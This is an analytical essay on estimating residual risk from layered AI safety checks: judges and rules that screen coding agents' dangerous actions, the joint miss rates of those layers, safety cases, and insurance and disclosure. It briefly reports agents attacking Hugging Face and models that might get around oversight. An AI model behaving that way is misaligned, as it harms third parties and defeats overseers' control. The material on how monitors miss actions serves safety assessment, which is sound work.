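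Some of the evidence comes from physical security. Sagan, arguing against simply adding guards at nuclear sites, described three ways redundancy can backfire: a common error that defeats several guards, shirking by guards who rely on one another, and overcompensation, where extra protection encourages more risk. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common errors. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is.

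In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn suggests further ways a larger guard force might perform worse, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cites interviews and other evidence that such effects occurred at some US nuclear plants after regulators ordered more security in response to the September 2001 attacks. But he points out that more guards could still make plants substantially safer.

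The evidence for AI is indirect. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed fewer hidden faults after a successful task, which suggests that apparent safety can reduce attention. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval cannot show how adding a layer changes behaviour, because users chose their own mode.

A deployer can test for risk compensation directly by introducing a new layer for a random half of its teams. It can then compare the two groups on how many dangerous actions the agents attempt, what permissions people give them and how often reviewers catch planted faults. If the teams with the new layer take more risk, the deployer should estimate how much the layer helps using those teams' higher number of attempted dangerous actions and lower reviewer catch rate.

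## How is an estimate for a whole deployment put together, and who uses one?

An analyst estimates the expected number of failures across many organisations by multiplying the number of demands by the joint miss rate, then correcting for deployers that run fewer layers and for failures that hit every deployer at once. Developers, regulators and insurers can all use this estimate, but most of what they publish or ask for does not include a final figure.

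### A worked estimate

This example is illustrative. Only its miss rates come from measurements, namely Yang's test of rules and model judges on 560 dangerous actions.

Suppose 500 organisations run coding agents, and each organisation's agents propose 100 dangerous actions a year. Every organisation checks these actions with the rules and one of the judges from that test. The two layers both missed 7 of the 560 actions, a joint miss rate of 1.25%. Call a dangerous action that gets past both layers a leak:

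500 × 100 × 7/560 = 625 leaks a year

The exact 95% interval for 7 misses in 560 runs is 0.50% to 2.56%, which gives 250 to 1,280 leaks a year. If leaks are independent, year-to-year chance would move the count by only about 50 up or down, so nearly all the uncertainty in this range comes from the small number of joint misses in the test. The figure of 625 also assumes that the human reviewer makes no mistakes, because the test counted every action a layer escalated as stopped.

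Now suppose 25 of the organisations have switched off the rules and run only the judge, which misses 10.5% of dangerous actions:

475 × 100 × 0.0125 + 25 × 100 × 0.105 ≈ 856 leaks a year

These 25 organisations are 5% of the total and account for 31% of the leaks. If the judge's miss rate is exact, the range becomes about 500 to 1,480.

The last step adds a shared failure. Suppose there is a 1-in-50 chance each year that a faulty update disables the judge everywhere for two weeks. The rules alone miss 13.4% of dangerous actions. If all 500 organisations normally ran both layers, there would be about 258 leaks in those two weeks instead of 24. But the average over many years would rise by only (258 − 24) / 50, or about 5 leaks a year.

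Reporting only the yearly average would hide the outage almost completely. In the year it happens, the outage adds about as many leaks in a fortnight as the 25 weaker organisations cause every year.

The two problems also make each other worse. When the judge fails, the 25 organisations without rules have no protection, so all 96 of their dangerous actions in those two weeks get through. This raises the total for the outage from 258 to 341, and the yearly average for the whole example is about 862.

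### Which inputs matter most

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Effect on the basic figure of 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 500 | Assumed, though a regulator could count them | Twice as many gives 1,250 |
| Dangerous actions per organisation | 100 a year | Guess | 10 gives 63; 1,000 gives 6,250 |
| Joint miss rate | 1.25% | 7 misses in 560 | The exact interval gives 250 to 1,280 |
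| Organisations with only the judge | 25 | Guess | Each one adds about 9 |
| Yearly chance of an outage | 1 in 50 | Guess | 1 in 10 would add 23 |

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the number of dangerous actions, which is a guess. If the true number could be ten times higher or lower than 100, and this error is independent of the error in the joint miss rate, the combined range is about 55 to 7,200 leaks a year. Measuring the joint miss rate perfectly would only narrow the range to between 63 and 6,250.

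Counting dangerous actions would help far more. Suppose each organisation's agents take 500,000 actions a year, and reviewers find four dangerous ones in a random sample of 20,000 from all the organisations. The estimate is then 100 dangerous actions a year for each organisation, with an interval from 27 to 256, and the combined range for leaks shrinks to about 160 to 2,500.

An interval of this kind does not cover a change in the type of action. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the cloud and identity actions they had not been written for. If the 500 organisations mostly did that kind of work and the two layers failed independently, the total would be about 2,800, more than twice the upper end of the interval from the test. The miss rates also come from a test with no attacker, so the estimate does not cover deliberate misuse.

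### From leaks to harm

The example starts with a danger already chosen for study and stops before any damage occurs. Published frameworks also try to cover how dangers are chosen and what damage results.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with how to choose which dangers to assess. It argues that assessors tend to test a few familiar hazards and don't document their reasons. In its method, an assessor works through a list of the system's features under four headings: capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life the system could affect. The assessor traces paths forward from a feature to a possible harm, as in an event tree, and backward from a harm to the features that could enable it, as in a fault tree.

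Each path then receives a likelihood band and a severity band, and a workbook combines the bands into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because new AI systems have no failure history to support exact probabilities. In the worked example, 625 and 856 would fall in the same band, so the report card would not show the effect of the 25 weaker organisations. The full range of 55 to 7,200 would span three bands.

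An engineer cannot assess a model as if it were a power grid. A grid consists of generators, breakers and lines with known failure rates, but a neural network does not divide into parts like these. The stack of safety measures around the model does, so an analyst can estimate its joint miss rate without looking inside the model.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carry the calculation through to money. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors:

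yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to split it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Estimators give the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it did. Multiplying these chances gives the overall estimate without assuming that the steps are independent.

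Other dependencies are harder to handle. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, but the review says this assumption can rarely be justified. In the worked example, organisations with careless staff might both propose more dangerous actions and switch off more layers. If the 25 weaker organisations each proposed 300 dangerous actions instead of 100, the total would rise from 856 to about 1,380.

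The review also describes a second approach, which uses a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a set limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Safety layers can be included as causes that lower the risk. The tables grow quickly as causes are added, and a yes-or-no effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers responding to a new defence. People who developed both approaches helped write the review, so it is not an outside judgement of either.

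Murray and colleagues compare the damage without AI to the damage when attackers have unrestricted access to it. In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. These results describe inherent risk, which is the risk before any safety layer acts. To estimate residual risk, which is the risk that remains afterwards, an analyst has to estimate how much the layers delay attackers, as the misuse safety case does. Multiplying the extra damage by a joint miss rate is not enough, because an attacker who fails can try again.

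### Where expert judgement comes in

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a formal procedure for estimating inputs that nobody has data for, with experts from varied backgrounds and training in how to judge probabilities. One such procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and then estimate again.

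Murray and colleagues used a version of this method for one of their nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each input, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The group then discussed its disagreements in an online workshop, and everyone gave a second set of estimates. With ten inputs and five levels of AI capability, each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates per round.

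A computer combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Using one expert per draw preserves the links between that person's answers. For example, someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to be skilled.

A single high estimate can dominate the average. If three experts estimate 10, 100 and 1,000 dangerous actions per organisation a year, the middle estimate gives 625 leaks, but the average, 370, gives about 2,300. Similarly, the average damage in the ransomware model was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

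The researchers checked whether the experts' stated uncertainty made sense. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, so the researchers measured the correlation between the width of the range and the best guess's distance from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some answers were also odd. One expert's estimate was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that value, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of capability.

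For the other eight models, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated AI's effect by playing five different experts. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its totals were sometimes less than a tenth of theirs. The five simulated experts' estimates were also closer to one another than the human experts' were. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because five characters played by one model may share the same mistakes, much as judges built on similar models do.

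None of these checks compares an estimate with what happened. As Murray and colleagues say, all the experts could be far from the true value. Comparing old forecasts with real losses is difficult because, according to Jackson and colleagues, reports of the same kind of damage differ widely and seldom record whether the attacker used AI. Deployers can more easily check judgements about their own layers. They can ask their experts to predict a miss rate before a test, then give more weight on other questions to the experts whose predictions came closest to the result.

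### What developers and regulators ask for

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. Safety cases don't have to include a probability.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases its argument on an error rate, ε. The developer has to show that training has come close to the intended result, that a system trained this way makes few enough mistakes, that the error rate will not drift past ε in use, and that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that rate. The last claim depends on how many decisions the system makes. At 50,000 decisions a year, an error rate of one in 10,000 means about five errors a year, which is too many if a single error could be catastrophic.

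OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, the company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

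The guidelines cover this stage of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend live monitoring with high recall and alerts that can automatically pause a run. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so a developer that measured it on known cases would have one input for an estimate like the one above.

By November, OpenAI had extended the approach to products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and uses several layers of protection at each stage, from training to public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. It is right to judge the protections together, but a finding that they are "sufficient" doesn't give outsiders a number they could check.

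The same is true of the company's older release rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability only when it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. When OpenAI revised these rules in 2025, it also promised to publish reports on how well its safeguards work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

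OpenAI has since tightened how it responds to security alerts. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the process that caused it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A rule like this can greatly shorten a failure that sets off an alert. It would not shorten the two-week outage in the example if the alerts came from the disabled judge.

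Most companies still manage these risks voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions have started to turn some of the practices into law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight.

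Neither the European code nor California's law specifies how to calculate a risk. Jackson and colleagues report that the European code requires providers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, without defining what those are. California's law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, without specifying how likely that harm must be. The British guidance on fuel tanks, by contrast, gives a tolerable frequency for each number of deaths, so an operator can tell whether another safety layer is needed.

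Even a rough estimate can be enough to decide whether a deployment meets such a limit. Suppose a regulator would tolerate 20 leaks a year across the 500 organisations. The whole range of 55 to 7,200 is above that, so the organisations need better protection wherever in the range the true figure lies. If the limit were 10,000, they would meet it. The regulator would need better data to decide only if the limit fell inside the range.

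Industry may set common limits before governments do. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It said common standards would let a company be cautious without losing ground to rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

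### How an insurer could use the estimate

Insurers need an estimate to set a price. They usually base it on past claims, which go out of date quickly for AI. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers use safety test results in place of some of the missing claims data, and adjust each price for the safeguards the customer has installed.

The worked example shows how large the adjustment could be. Suppose one leak in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $200,000. An organisation with both layers has 1.25 leaks a year and expected annual claims of $2,500, while one with only the judge has 10.5 leaks a year and expected annual claims of $21,000.

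If the insurer could not tell them apart and charged everyone the average, each would pay about $3,400, not counting the insurer's own costs. The 475 better-protected organisations would be paying more than their risk justified. As some of them dropped their cover, the average risk of the remaining customers and the price would rise. Insurers call this adverse selection. The insurer could prevent much of it by asking customers which layers they run and testing the answers.

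The premium also has to match the risk for the length of the policy. If a customer switches off its rules the day after buying cover, its expected claims rise to more than eight times what the premium was meant to cover. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require regular testing, and to work with the companies that supply the models to monitor customers' controls. They also propose that insurers ask for a structured technical report before settling a major claim. If those reports recorded what each layer did, insurers would gradually build up counts of how often layers fail together, which most deployers lack.

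The accumulation risk in this example is modest because the rules still work during the two-week outage and each leak does limited damage. If every organisation ran both layers, the outage would raise one insurer's expected claims for the year from $1.25 million to about $1.7 million. A supplier failure that disabled both layers would produce about 1,900 leaks and $3.8 million of claims in the same two weeks.

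### Has any laboratory published its residual risk?

In a December 2025 MIRI essay on reliability, an engineer wrote that, to the engineer's knowledge, no major AI laboratory had published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work. According to the essay, decision-makers in mature industries see the risk before protection, the proposed measures and the risk that remains, so they can tell how much the measures reduce the risk.

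OpenAI's later statements do not contradict this. They describe more layers, more reviews and stricter conditions for release, but their standards for the remaining risk are "sufficient" and "sufficiently minimized". Anthropic is the most likely exception, because its policy has provided for risk reports since February 2026. The essay's statement would be out of date if any of those reports gave a numerical estimate of the remaining risk, rather than a verdict such as "low".

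Laboratories have published many of the inputs to such an estimate. Anthropic has given miss rates for auto mode and its classifiers, and OpenAI has given refusal rates for jailbreak attempts. The study of ChatGPT conversations by Williams and colleagues comes closer to an estimate for a whole deployment, because its rates of misbehaviour come from real use. To get from a rate of misbehaviour to a risk, someone still has to estimate how often the misbehaviour leads to harm and how serious the harm is.

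The essay also considers a much larger risk than leaks from coding agents, which is that advanced AI could kill everyone. Oil and gas companies, by its rough account, accept no single source of risk with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing one death, and NASA accepts a 1-in-270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. For AI, the author takes a risk of 5% to 10% from a survey of experts and suggests that an international ban on superintelligence might reduce it by a factor of ten to 100. Both the risk and the reduction are guesses unsupported by test data. A laboratory could publish a well-supported estimate for its coding agent long before it could publish one for extinction.

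### Do published numbers help or mislead?

The main argument for publishing numerical estimates is that other people can correct them. If one expert thinks agents propose ten dangerous actions a year and another thinks 1,000, a report that calls the risk "low" will not show that they disagree. Murray and colleagues published their estimates in the hope that experts would find exactly where they disagree and improve the numbers. They add that a company cannot say how much its safeguards reduce risk if it never measures that risk.

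The essay also argues that if a company exposes the public to a danger and says its plans make that danger acceptable, it should, in fairness, tell the public how much danger it thinks is left and why.

Sceptics can point out that Murray and colleagues themselves advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. People tend to drop such warnings when they repeat numbers. A total also leaves out any failure nobody thought of. Methods from nuclear power assume that engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for AI systems that handle open-ended tasks.

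A company can also choose assumptions that give the estimate it wants. In the worked example, an organisation that wanted a reassuring figure could assume ten dangerous actions each and the lowest miss rate in the interval, and report 25 leaks a year. A critic citing the same test could assume 1,000 actions and the highest miss rate, and report 12,800. The essay favours publication but acknowledges that industrial companies often resort to motivated reasoning to avoid a rating that would shut down a plant. It also says most companies keep their risk estimates private because any number would bring bad press.

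These objections are strongest against a single total published without its workings. They are much weaker when a table lists the inputs and marks which are measured and which are guesses, because readers can replace a guess they reject and see how much the total changes. Such a table would show that the estimates of 25 and 12,800 differ mainly because they assume different numbers of dangerous actions proposed by agents, which the deployers could find out by sampling their logs.

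Some details should stay private, because attackers could use a list of the cases that every layer misses. Jackson and colleagues recommend disclosure in tiers and independent evaluation. A deployer could publish its miss counts, intervals and assumptions, but show the missed cases themselves only to a regulator or an outside evaluator. The regulator or evaluator could also check whether the guesses were reasonable.
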